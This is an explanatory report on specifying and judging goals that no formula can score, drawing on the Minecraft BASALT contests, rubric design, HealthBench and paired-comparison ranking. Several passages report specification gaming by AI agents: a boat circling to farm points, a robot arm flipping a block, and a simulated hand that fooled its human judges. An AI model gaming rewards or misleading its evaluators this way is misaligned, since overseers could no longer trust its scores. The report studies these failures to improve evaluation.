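# Goals without a formula: specifying them and judging methods against them with human panels

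## What it means for a goal to have no formula

A goal has no formula when nobody can write a function that takes an outcome and returns a number for how good it is. People then have to judge how well an attempt went. A 2022 contest for programs that play Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them, included one task that such a function could score and another that it couldn't. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which was one of the BASALT competitions.

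One task is to obtain a diamond shovel. The game tracks exactly what a player is carrying, so a short program can score the task. It adds points each time the player reaches a new stage on the way to the shovel, and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. The organisers ran each entry 20 times, in a fresh world each time, and kept its best score.

The other task puts the player in the mountains with a bucket of water and instructions to "build a beautiful waterfall", then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. The organisers supplied no scoring program for this task. A program could check that water is falling, but not whether the waterfall is "beautiful" or the picture "scenic", and the task is mostly about those two qualities.

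The waterfall is a goal without a formula because nobody can write a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. People who train language models call such tasks "non-verifiable", and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written scoring criteria, puts the vast majority of real-world tasks in this class.

A rough test for telling the two kinds of task apart comes from *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on designing tasks for AI systems that use the command line. Two experts each write a checking program from the task description. If the description is complete, any attempt that passes one program will also pass the other. The waterfall fails this test because one expert might measure the height of the drop and the other the range of colours in the picture. Bercovich tells task authors to reject requests such as "make this game more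 fun" because the grading would be subjective. A task author could rewrite that request as "make the average playing session a tenth longer", which any two experts would check in much the same way. But that is a different goal, because a game could meet it by being habit-forming without being more fun.

### Why the formula is missing

People can sometimes recognise success without being able to state the rule they are using, as when they judge whether a waterfall is handsome or a simulated robot's backflip is clean. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first BASALT contest, gives article summaries as another example, because whether a summary is good depends on which details matter most, and those change with every article. Most work with human judges relies on the observation in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna,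 Uesato and colleagues, 2020) that it is often easier to evaluate whether someone has achieved an outcome than to specify the outcome explicitly.

In other cases people differ about what success is. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses the rating of jokes as an example. When two people laugh at different jokes, neither has made a mistake that a sharper definition would fix. With enough patience, it might be possible to write down each person's taste, but there would still be no formula for "funny".

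Some goals also lack a usable formula mainly because people cannot see the outcome it would take as input, even though everyone could state and accept the rule itself. A radiologist looking at a scan wants to know whether a tumour is there, but finding out may take a biopsy, surgery or years of follow-up. In other cases, the outcome is present but out of sight. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged how well it grasped an object. Training on those judgements produced a hand that hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the judges.

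Helpfulness is hard to specify mainly because its rules are unstated. Shah and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A good human assistant would point this out before buying anything, and might even refuse. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which an assistant should hold off, though most people would recognise this one. Helpfulness also raises the other two difficulties, because users want different things from an assistant and because bad advice may look fine until someone acts on it.

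People disagree about what makes a life go well, and philosophers have built rival theories of wellbeing. The effects of a conversation or a video on someone's life also appear late, and people may never trace them. The same proposal suggests training recommender systems, the programs that pick what a user sees next, to promote content that people predict would improve the user's wellbeing. The judges in this scheme are therefore guessing about effects that have not happened yet. According to a footnote, people may reasonably disagree about such predictions, and the method can only match those of a particular person.

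### What goes wrong with a stand-in

Engineers who lack a formula for a goal usually substitute a proxy, a quantity they can measure. This often works well enough. The best-known case where it failed is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a program (the "agent") to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent by trial and error towards whatever earns it the most reward. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game's score comes from hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing.

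The agent found a lagoon off the course where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. They had collected around 60 examples by 2020. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. To prevent this, the designers would have to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the block must line up with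 the top of the blue one. Designers can easily forget such conditions until a failure makes them obvious.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Shah and colleagues trace the problem to how a training algorithm uses a reward function. The algorithm treats it as a correct statement of what to do in every situation that can arise, including those the designer never pictured, while the designer meant it only as evidence about what they wanted. The CoastRunners score was decent evidence on the ordinary course but worthless in the lagoon, and the algorithm had no way to discount it there.

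A proxy that is safe to use for monitoring an agent can give very bad results when the agent is trained to maximise it. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Minecraft play, uses the number of right mouse clicks as a rough guide to how many blocks a player has placed. People building a house click around 180 times, so an agent that never clicks has probably built nothing. *BEDD* recommends watching such numbers during training but warns against optimising them, since an agent can keep clicking without building a wall. Better algorithms make this problem worse because they find the loophole, whereas a weak one may miss it and do roughly what the designer hoped.

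The same problem occurs in organisations, as Steven Kerr described in a 1975 paper, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he updated in 1995. In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained loudly, while those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames, among other things, a fascination with "objective" criteria. He argues that simple numerical standards may succeed where work is highly predictable, but that elsewhere people tend to pursue the standards instead of the goal. His evidence is a set of cases, some open to other readings. For example, he reports that a Florida county paid psychiatrists $325 for finding a person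 incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and that 570 of 598 proceedings in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. Nobody knows how many would have ended that way at equal pay. The insurance case is stronger evidence because the staff had put the loophole into words.

Even a goal written out in more detail, as a rubric, can reward the wrong thing, just as a game score can. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what a judge should look for and how to score it, and developers now use rubrics as reward functions for tasks that no program can check. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically generated rubrics for questions that the available evidence cannot answer. One task requires a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based strictly on a closed packet of evidence. An honest answer must say that the packet does not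 settle the question, but the generated rubric gave a higher score to an answer that made an unsupported inference.

### What a panel's answer means

That leaves asking people to look at the outcomes directly. An item is one thing to be judged, such as a response, a conversation or a video. A rater is a person who judges items for an evaluation, and a panel is the set of raters whose judgements the evaluator uses together. A panel can serve two quite different purposes, and the evaluator needs to know which one is intended before recruiting anyone.

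The panel may define the standard. In that case, the standard is whatever the raters, or the population they represent, prefer, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. Or the panel may provide evidence about a correct answer that exists independently of it, in which case the raters could all be wrong.

Suppose ten people rate a joke, and six find it funny. The evaluator has learned that the joke amuses about six people in ten, and none of the raters is wrong. If a second panel from the same population also splits about six to four, the result is reliable even though individuals disagree. If the evaluator trained the raters until they agreed, or dropped the four who did not laugh, the panel would no longer measure how many people in the population find the joke funny.

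Now suppose ten radiologists look at a scan and six see a tumour. The tumour is either there or not, so at least four of them are wrong. The split is a sign that the scan is hard to read or the readers need training, not that their tastes differ. Raising agreement makes sense here, provided the readers converge on the truth and not on a shared habit.

Some tasks can be treated either way, so someone has to choose. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a platform that asks raters whether a post is "dehumanizing". If the platform's policy fixes a right answer for every post, a divided vote means only that the post is hard to judge. If the policy is a general guide, the percentage of raters who call a post dehumanizing is itself the answer, and a post at 90 percent is more dehumanizing than one at 60 percent.

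In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne finds the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots using people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne reads the OpenAI raters as extensions of the designers, so that the correct answer is whatever the designers would have said, and the Anthropic raters as independent evidence. A third possibility is a panel with its own authority to decide. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but a random or representative group might if the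 developers consent to be bound by it. On his account, the usual agreement statistics suit panels that track a fact or the designers' views, but not panels that represent the spread of opinion in a population or settle the matter by their own authority.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same items agree. Validity is how far a measurement captures the goal it is meant to capture. If every rater prefers whichever waterfall video has the brighter sky, the panel is perfectly reliable, but it measures sky brightness instead of the intended goal.

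High agreement therefore does not show that a panel is right about a matter of fact, and a panel that makes mistakes can give the same score to two programs of different accuracy. Suppose a panel labels 100 scans and gets 90 right. A program that reads every scan correctly will match the panel on 90. A second program that repeats the panel's ten mistakes and adds ten of its own is right on only 80 scans, but it also matches the panel on 90. Resnick and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that no score against the panel can separate the two programs without some assumption about how their errors relate to the panel's, and they doubt that such assumptions are generally safe.

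An evaluator starts by describing the goal clearly enough to show whose judgement counts, because every later choice depends on that description. The evaluator then decides whether to collect scores or comparisons, who should sit on the panel, and how many raters it needs. Once the judgements are in, the evaluator measures how far the raters disagree and finds out why, which often leads to rewriting the description. It is safe to reach a verdict only after this step, and to train a system against the panel's judgements only after the verdict, because the system will learn to exploit any faults left in them. The last step is to check, where possible, what later happened to the people concerned.

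## Turning a word such as "helpful" into something raters can judge

When an evaluator asks raters to mark responses as "helpful", each rater decides privately what the word covers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make that decision openly. It adapts a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published for political science in 2001.

The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is those meanings narrowed to one explicit definition, which states what an observer would look for and how the observations combine. The measurement instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, including the raters, their written guidelines and the scoring rule. The measurements are the scores the procedure produces.

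Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They narrow this idea to certain groups and to patterns of language that an observer can count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The total count measures how much demeaning text a response contains. To build the measurement instrument, the evaluator decides who will do the counting, writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs a pilot to find where the guidelines are ambiguous.

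### Skipping the definition

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both start from a broad definition of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, to apply it. The definitions leave open whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so workers may follow contradictory rules, and nobody can tell from the final score which rules they followed.

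The same gap appears in tests where every answer is right or wrong. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was designed with an interest in "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath with an interest in AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Researchers treat both as tests of mathematical reasoning, so two people can accept every mark and still disagree about what the total score means.

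A separate definition also lets more people take part in the debate, because someone who cannot assess a scoring program can still judge whether a definition is right. In an earlier short paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), the same researchers give the example of hate speech, which could mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. Policymakers and members of those groups can debate that choice before anyone builds a detector.

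The case for the framework rests on examples of muddled tests. Neither paper compares evaluations with and without an explicit definition. But the job-advice example below shows how much can depend on the definition.

### One request, two definitions

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that their manager is impossible and that they dread Mondays. They have one month's savings and no other job lined up. They ask whether to quit, and they want a straight answer with reasons, plus a resignation letter they can send.

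People use "helpful", the background concept, to mean carrying out a request, giving accurate information, being kind, saving someone time or keeping them from making a mistake. An evaluator could defend at least two narrower definitions.

Under the request definition, a response is helpful to the extent that it does what the user asked. The user is an adult who knows their own life, and an assistant that gives a talk on prudence instead of writing the letter overrides their judgement. Under the long-term definition, a response is helpful to the extent that it leaves the user better able to make a decision they will still be glad of in a year. Someone about to give up their only income may need a warning, like the user in the earlier example who was about to spend her rent on a necklace.

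Raters cannot check a response directly against either definition, so the evaluator derives criteria about visible features of the response. Suppose the assistant replies: "Yes, quit. You dread going to work, and the cause is your manager, who is unlikely to change. Here is your letter: Dear Sam, I am resigning and will leave at the end of my notice period. Thank you for the opportunity."

| Definition | Criterion | Does the reply meet it? |
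|---|---|---|
| Request | Gives a clear answer in the first two sentences | Yes |
| Request | Gives at least two reasons based on what the user wrote | Yes |
| Request | Includes a resignation letter that is ready to send | Yes |
| Long-term | Points out that the savings may run out before the user finds work | No |
| Long-term | Suggests at least one step short of resigning now | No |
| Long-term | Asks about a missing fact that could change the answer, or tells the user to check it | No |

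The instrument consists of the criteria, the raters and the rule that each "yes" earns one point. The measurements are three out of three under the request definition and zero out of three under the long-term one. Even if the raters agreed perfectly on all six criteria, the evaluator would still have two opposite verdicts. Recruiting more raters would not help, because the disagreement is about the definition.

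The two definitions do not always conflict. A reply could open with "Not yet", cite the savings and the lack of another offer as reasons, and warn that the money could run out before the user finds work. If it also suggested looking for a job while still employed, told the user to check their notice period, and attached a letter for later, it would meet all six criteria. An evaluator can measure how much the choice of definition matters by scoring a sample of responses both ways and counting how often the verdict changes.

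Defining "helpful" still leaves other parts of the measurement task undefined. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe such a task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and argue that all four parts need defining. In the job example, the amount might be the share of replies that meet all three criteria. Each instance must include the user's message as well as the reply, since a rater who sees only the reply cannot know about the savings. The population might be all messages in which ordinary users ask about leaving a job. If the evaluator instead used messages that testers had written to provoke reckless advice, the results would probably overstate how often ordinary users receive it.

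### From a paragraph to a checklist

The evaluator can give raters the definition as a single paragraph, a rubric that covers every item, or separate criteria for each item.

A paragraph of instructions takes the least work to write. For the long-term definition, it might read, "Choose the reply that would leave this user better placed to make a decision they will still be glad of in a year." The raters then decide for themselves how much each consideration matters, which suits a panel that is meant to define the standard. But the evaluator cannot tell from the results whether a reply lost because it ignored the savings or because its tone was cold.

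A general rubric gives raters more detail while keeping one scale for all items. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants that talk to patients, rates conversational quality on a rubric with scores up to 5. Each level assumes the assistant has met the requirements of the levels below it. A conversation scores 1, for example, if the responses are consistently uninformative, so wordy that they obscure the key information, or so brief that they seem dismissive. Conversations too short to judge get a 4. Because the scale never changes, the evaluator can compare scores across conversations, but the rater still has to decide whether a long answer suited the situation.

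With criteria written for each item, the evaluator can name the savings, the letter and the notice period. But experts write different criteria for the same item. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. In one case, the annotators' scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Item-specific criteria may therefore move some of the disagreement from scoring the responses to writing the criteria, where nobody will see it if only one expert writes each rubric.

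Poor criteria can also mislead careful raters. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to choose the better of two responses, where guessing would be right half the time. They were right 92 percent of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61 percent of the time with rubrics generated by a language model.

### HealthBench

The best-known large collection of item-specific criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how AI models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria (National Law Review, *HealthBench*), or about ten per conversation.

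Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the design. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. It also carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do. A grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score for the conversation is:

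score = (points for all criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive points available)

In one of their examples, a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but gave no doses and did not tell the user to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. The points reflect a judgement about how much an emergency call matters compared with a correct dose, and other physicians might have set them differently.

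The treatment of negative scores also affects the result. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official protocol, which averages the conversation scores and then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues give a version that limits each response's score to that range before averaging. Suppose a test consisted of the haemophilia response and another of their examples, which scored 0.5. The first method gives 0.19. The second gives 0.25 because it raises the dangerous response's negative score to 0, as if the response were only useless.

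HealthBench normally uses a language model as the grader, and OpenAI checked its judgements against those of physicians. Physicians agreed with one another between 55 and 75 percent of the time, and the model agreed with physicians at about the same rate. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports these figures and reanalyses 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, finding that they gave conflicting answers in 22.5 percent of cases. The data cover only 34 criteria, all of them "consensus criteria" that recur across conversations, so the figures are weak evidence of how often physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation.

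Borgohain and Mariathas also examined what was associated with disagreement among graders. Graders disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where a separate group of physicians had marked the conversation as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2 percent where there was no such uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4 percent of cases where the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. Physicians apparently have more trouble agreeing on a response when they must guess at the patient's circumstances than when the medical question is open. But these markings explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause.

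### What annotators made of "heavy embellishment"

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but for some goals the relevant experts are people who know the subject from their own lives. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether AI-generated images show culturally important objects appropriately. They held hour-long online workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at images of objects from their own communities, discussed which ones could be shown to the public, and listed the features that mattered. The researchers turned these discussions into yes-or-no criteria for six objects, and an image passed only if it met every criterion for its object.

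The researcher who had run the workshops for an object then applied its rubric to 50 new images. A colleague who had not met the participants did the same. One criterion for the guide cane, a mobility aid for blind people, was that its body "must have sections that are a white color". The two annotators agreed on 88 percent of the images. The colleague had taken "sections" to mean at least two, so changing the wording to "at least one section" would probably resolve the disagreement.

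Another criterion was that a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, must not contain "heavy embellishment". The annotators agreed on only 58 percent of the images, compared with about 50 percent if both had guessed by tossing a coin. The workshop researcher remembered that participants liked patterns woven into the gold border but disliked added decoration on the body of the saree. The colleague had only the written criterion and took it to rule out any embellishment.

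The pair still gave the same final verdict on 94 percent of the saree images, probably because most images failed for some other reason. Only 12 percent passed when the workshop researcher marked them. When an image must meet every criterion, high agreement on the verdict can hide disagreement about what one criterion means. Evaluators should therefore check agreement on each criterion separately.

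### What a narrower criterion costs

"At least one white section" leaves a rater less to interpret than "heavy embellishment" does. Breaking a broad quality into narrow criteria often makes a panel more reliable, but not always. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of how people and models score students' written answers, human raters agreed better on overall performance than on many of the individual criteria. They reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and on 5 of 31 in economics. Two raters may both think an answer is middling while giving it credit for different things. In the HealthBench data, the criterion being applied accounted for no more than 7 percent of the variation in disagreement, so better wording alone would probably not have led the physicians to agree.

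Even a narrow criterion can be unclear. The raters in *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of scored student essays, disagreed about how to score essays that were supposed to address several components. Some gave a high score if the whole essay kept to one component, while others required it to cover all of them and nothing else. The raters suggested using more labelled examples during training and describing every half-point on the scale.

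Some evidence suggests that examples help. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics given to two language models and compared the models' scores with those of human raters. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the quality of ideas in one set of essays, adding context and three sample essays raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.47 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1's stayed at 0.55. The human scores stayed fixed throughout, so the study cannot show whether the extra material would help people agree with one another.

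The more serious problem is validity, because a narrow criterion usually measures a sign of a quality instead of the quality itself. In the job example, a reply could urge the user to resign today, mention the risk in its last line, and still meet the savings criterion. None of the six criteria covers kindness, although many people would include it in "helpful". An evaluator who wanted high agreement might leave it out on purpose, since raters are likely to differ about what is kind.

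Johnson and colleagues left out of their rubric features that participants disagreed about, including red reflective tape on a guide cane, which often signals that the user is deafblind. This made the rubric simpler and easier to defend as a shared view. But raters could now pass or fail an image without considering a feature that matters a great deal to some cane users. The researchers acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks reproducing the dominant view within a community.

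An evaluator can reduce the harm from incomplete criteria by asking raters for an overall judgement as well as a rating on each criterion. Items that meet every criterion but get a poor overall rating are worth reading first, because they show what the criteria leave out.

### Testing whether the instrument measures the goal

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Four of them lead to tests that an evaluator with modest resources can run on the job-advice rubric.

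Content validity is how well the definition covers the important parts of the background concept, and how well the instrument matches the definition. To test it, the evaluator can show some careers advisers and people who have left jobs the user's message without the rubric, and ask what a helpful reply must do. If most of them name something that no criterion covers, the rubric has a gap. If nobody names one of its criteria, the evaluator needs a good reason to keep it. Johnson and colleagues found serious errors through a similar comparison. They had GPT-4o write a rubric for images of a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch. One criterion required a screen for visual feedback, which a blind user cannot use, while the community's rubric ruled out devices with a laptop's or calculator's screen.

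Convergent validity is how closely the scores match those from another instrument already validated for the same or a similar concept. The evaluator could first check that experienced careers advisers give trustworthy rankings, then have them rank 50 replies without the rubric. Kendall's tau would measure how closely their order matches the order of the rubric scores. A low value would indicate a problem but wouldn't identify its source. For example, the advisers and the rubric could both be working as intended if the advisers had the long-term definition in mind and the rubric follows the request definition.

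This test should use new replies and new judges. Johnson and colleagues' rubrics matched the majority view of workshop participants on over 80 percent of images, a respectable result given that the participants themselves split on 33 percent. But the researchers had written the rubrics from the same participants' comments on the same images, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Predictive validity is how well the scores predict something outside the definition that should be related to it. If the request criteria work, users who receive low-scoring replies should be more likely to repeat their request in the next message. If the long-term criteria work, users who received high-scoring replies should be more likely to say six months later that they are glad of what they decided. The evaluator needs to compare users in similar situations, because someone with a year's savings may be content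 after any advice. If the prediction fails, Wallach and colleagues suggest trying a second instrument built on the same definition. If the second instrument predicts the outcome, the first instrument is probably at fault, not the definition.

The evaluator should also check that the scores do not just track something else, such as reply length. Wallach and colleagues call this discriminant validity. A rubric that passes these tests for job advice would need retesting before anyone used it for advice on leaving a marriage, where the user's savings may matter less and their safety more.

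## Comparing methods by paired judgements: the Minecraft BASALT competitions

Once an evaluator has defined the goal and written criteria for it, raters can apply the criteria in two ways. They can score each item, say from 1 to 5, or compare two items and choose the better one. The method affects how closely raters agree, how long they take and what the evaluator can conclude.

### What scores and pairs record

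A score records how good a reply is. An evaluator needs to know this when deciding whether an assistant's job advice is good enough to release, because the better of two replies can still be bad.

Scores can mislead because raters use the same scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give two replies 2 and 1, while a lenient rater would give them 4 and 3. Both prefer the first reply. But if the strict rater scores only the first reply and the lenient rater only the second, the worse reply wins 3 to 2. A single rater can cause the same error if they score one system's replies in the morning and the other's in the afternoon, and their standards drift in between.

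A paired judgement avoids this problem because the rater is equally strict with both items. But it records only which item is better, not whether either is any good, and a single judgement does not show how large the difference is.

In both formats, raters should not know which system produced an item, because they may favour a name they recognise. The evaluator should randomise the order of items and, for pairs, which one goes on the left. A draw option lets raters who see no difference say so instead of inventing one, though careless raters can use it to save effort. Asking for written reasons makes careless raters easier to catch.

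### How the format changes the results

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by rating and by paired comparison. Five experts judged each of three kinds of painting. The experts first scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on composition, colouring and three other qualities. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs, with draws allowed.

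The experts agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W averaged 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores, and was higher for pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements in each format. The experts also seemed to use the scoring scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, although all of them had studied reference paintings for each level. Some of this gap may be due to the paintings, since experts in different categories scored different ones.

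The experts spent about 108 hours comparing pairs and 7 hours scoring. For the same money, the researchers could have paid for about 15 times as much scoring, and averaging over many more experts might have produced an equally stable ranking. The experts also always scored the paintings before comparing them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity with the paintings may have affected the results.

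Averaged scores can be accurate even when individual raters disagree a lot. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions matched images. The average correlation between two people's scores was only 0.654, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but the eight-person averages were close to the reference scores from the original dataset. An evaluator who can collect several scores per item may therefore not need paired judgements.

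Paired judgements seem to help most when raters might otherwise notice a fault in one item and miss it in another. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators marking translation errors agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they saw one at a time. The researchers think this is partly because annotators who see one translation at a time sometimes flag a mistake in one system's output and overlook the same mistake in the other's.

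Evaluators can also combine scoring with comparison by asking raters to score two outputs side by side. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a system that isolates sounds in a recording, reports that this narrowed the uncertainty about the difference between two models by up to about 20 percent compared with scoring each output on its own. Raters took about two minutes per item, twice as long as when they only chose the better output. But an output scored lower when it appeared next to a better one, so its score depended on the pairing. The paper therefore gives more weight to win rates and score differences than to average scores.

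Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently, using paired judgements to rank the paintings and then fixing the scale with paintings whose scores the experts had largely agreed on. This gives the evaluator both a ranking and an absolute level of quality, and the scores add little work.

### Turning wins into a scale

An evaluator with a dozen systems needs a way to combine thousands of separate wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each competitor i a strength s_i and assumes that:

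P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

The probability of winning depends only on differences in strength, so two equally strong competitors each win half the time. Adding 5 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, which means the model cannot show whether the whole group is good or bad.

Suppose system A beats system B in 60 comparisons out of 100. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the estimated difference in strength is ln(1.5) = 0.41. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples, is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.20. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.005 to 0.806 when calculated from unrounded values. A's true win rate could therefore be anywhere from just over 50 percent to 69 percent, and the interval barely excludes a tie.

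This calculation assumes 100 independent judgements. If instead ten raters made ten judgements each, and each rater chose the same system every time, the evaluator would in effect have only ten votes, split six to four. The standard error would be 0.65, and the interval would run from −0.86 to 1.67, which includes a tie. Real raters are less consistent, but using the same people repeatedly still widens the interval.

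The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If B also beats C by 60 to 40, the two differences in strength add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69 percent of the time. This works only if a single strength per competitor can explain the results, which it can't when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The Elo system used in chess is a similar method that updates ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and more of them if the win was surprising. On the usual chess scale, a 60 percent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If a game can move a rating by at most 32 points, a player with that lead gains about 13 for a win and loses about 19 for a defeat. After 60 wins and 40 defeats, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

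The BASALT organisers ranked the entries in both of their contests with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers published in 2006. Unlike Elo, TrueSkill stores an uncertainty alongside each competitor's estimated skill, so one result moves a newcomer's rating a long way but hardly moves the rating of a competitor with hundreds of results. TrueSkill also adds a draw margin. It assumes that a competitor's performance varies from match to match, and that a match is a draw when the two performances differ by less than the margin, so a draw is evidence that the two competitors are close in skill.

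### The 2021 contest

BASALT stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". The organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn what people want from human feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons, instead of from a scoring program. They therefore described four Minecraft tasks only in English:

- **FindCave:** explore a plain until you find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** build a waterfall and photograph it, as in the report's opening example. Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the agent threw a snowball to mark the moment of the picture.
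- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything.

The organisers also supplied recordings of people doing each task and a baseline agent trained to imitate them. Entrants could use almost any method, which Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) called a "no-holds-barred" approach in their proposal. The main restriction was that entrants could not extract extra information from the game.

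The organisers recorded videos of each agent in test worlds. Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed, so two agents with the same seed face the same landscape. A hired judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task from the same seed and decided which had done better. The organisers calculated separate TrueSkill scores for each task and collected thousands of comparisons, continuing until the ranking was reasonably stable.

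Judges might give too much weight to something unimportant, but the proposal did not treat this as a serious problem for the contest, because entrants were supposed to please the judges, whatever the organisers cared about. The proposal added that in a real application someone would have to check that the judgements matched real-world value.

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the final scores. The last column below shows what each of the top four teams would have averaged without the waterfall task.

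| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Average without waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

KAIROS won the contest because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, it would have come fourth, only slightly ahead of the baseline. The other leading teams depended less on their best tasks. Obsidian would have averaged 0.45 without FindCave, and NotYourRL 0.20 without the animal pen task.

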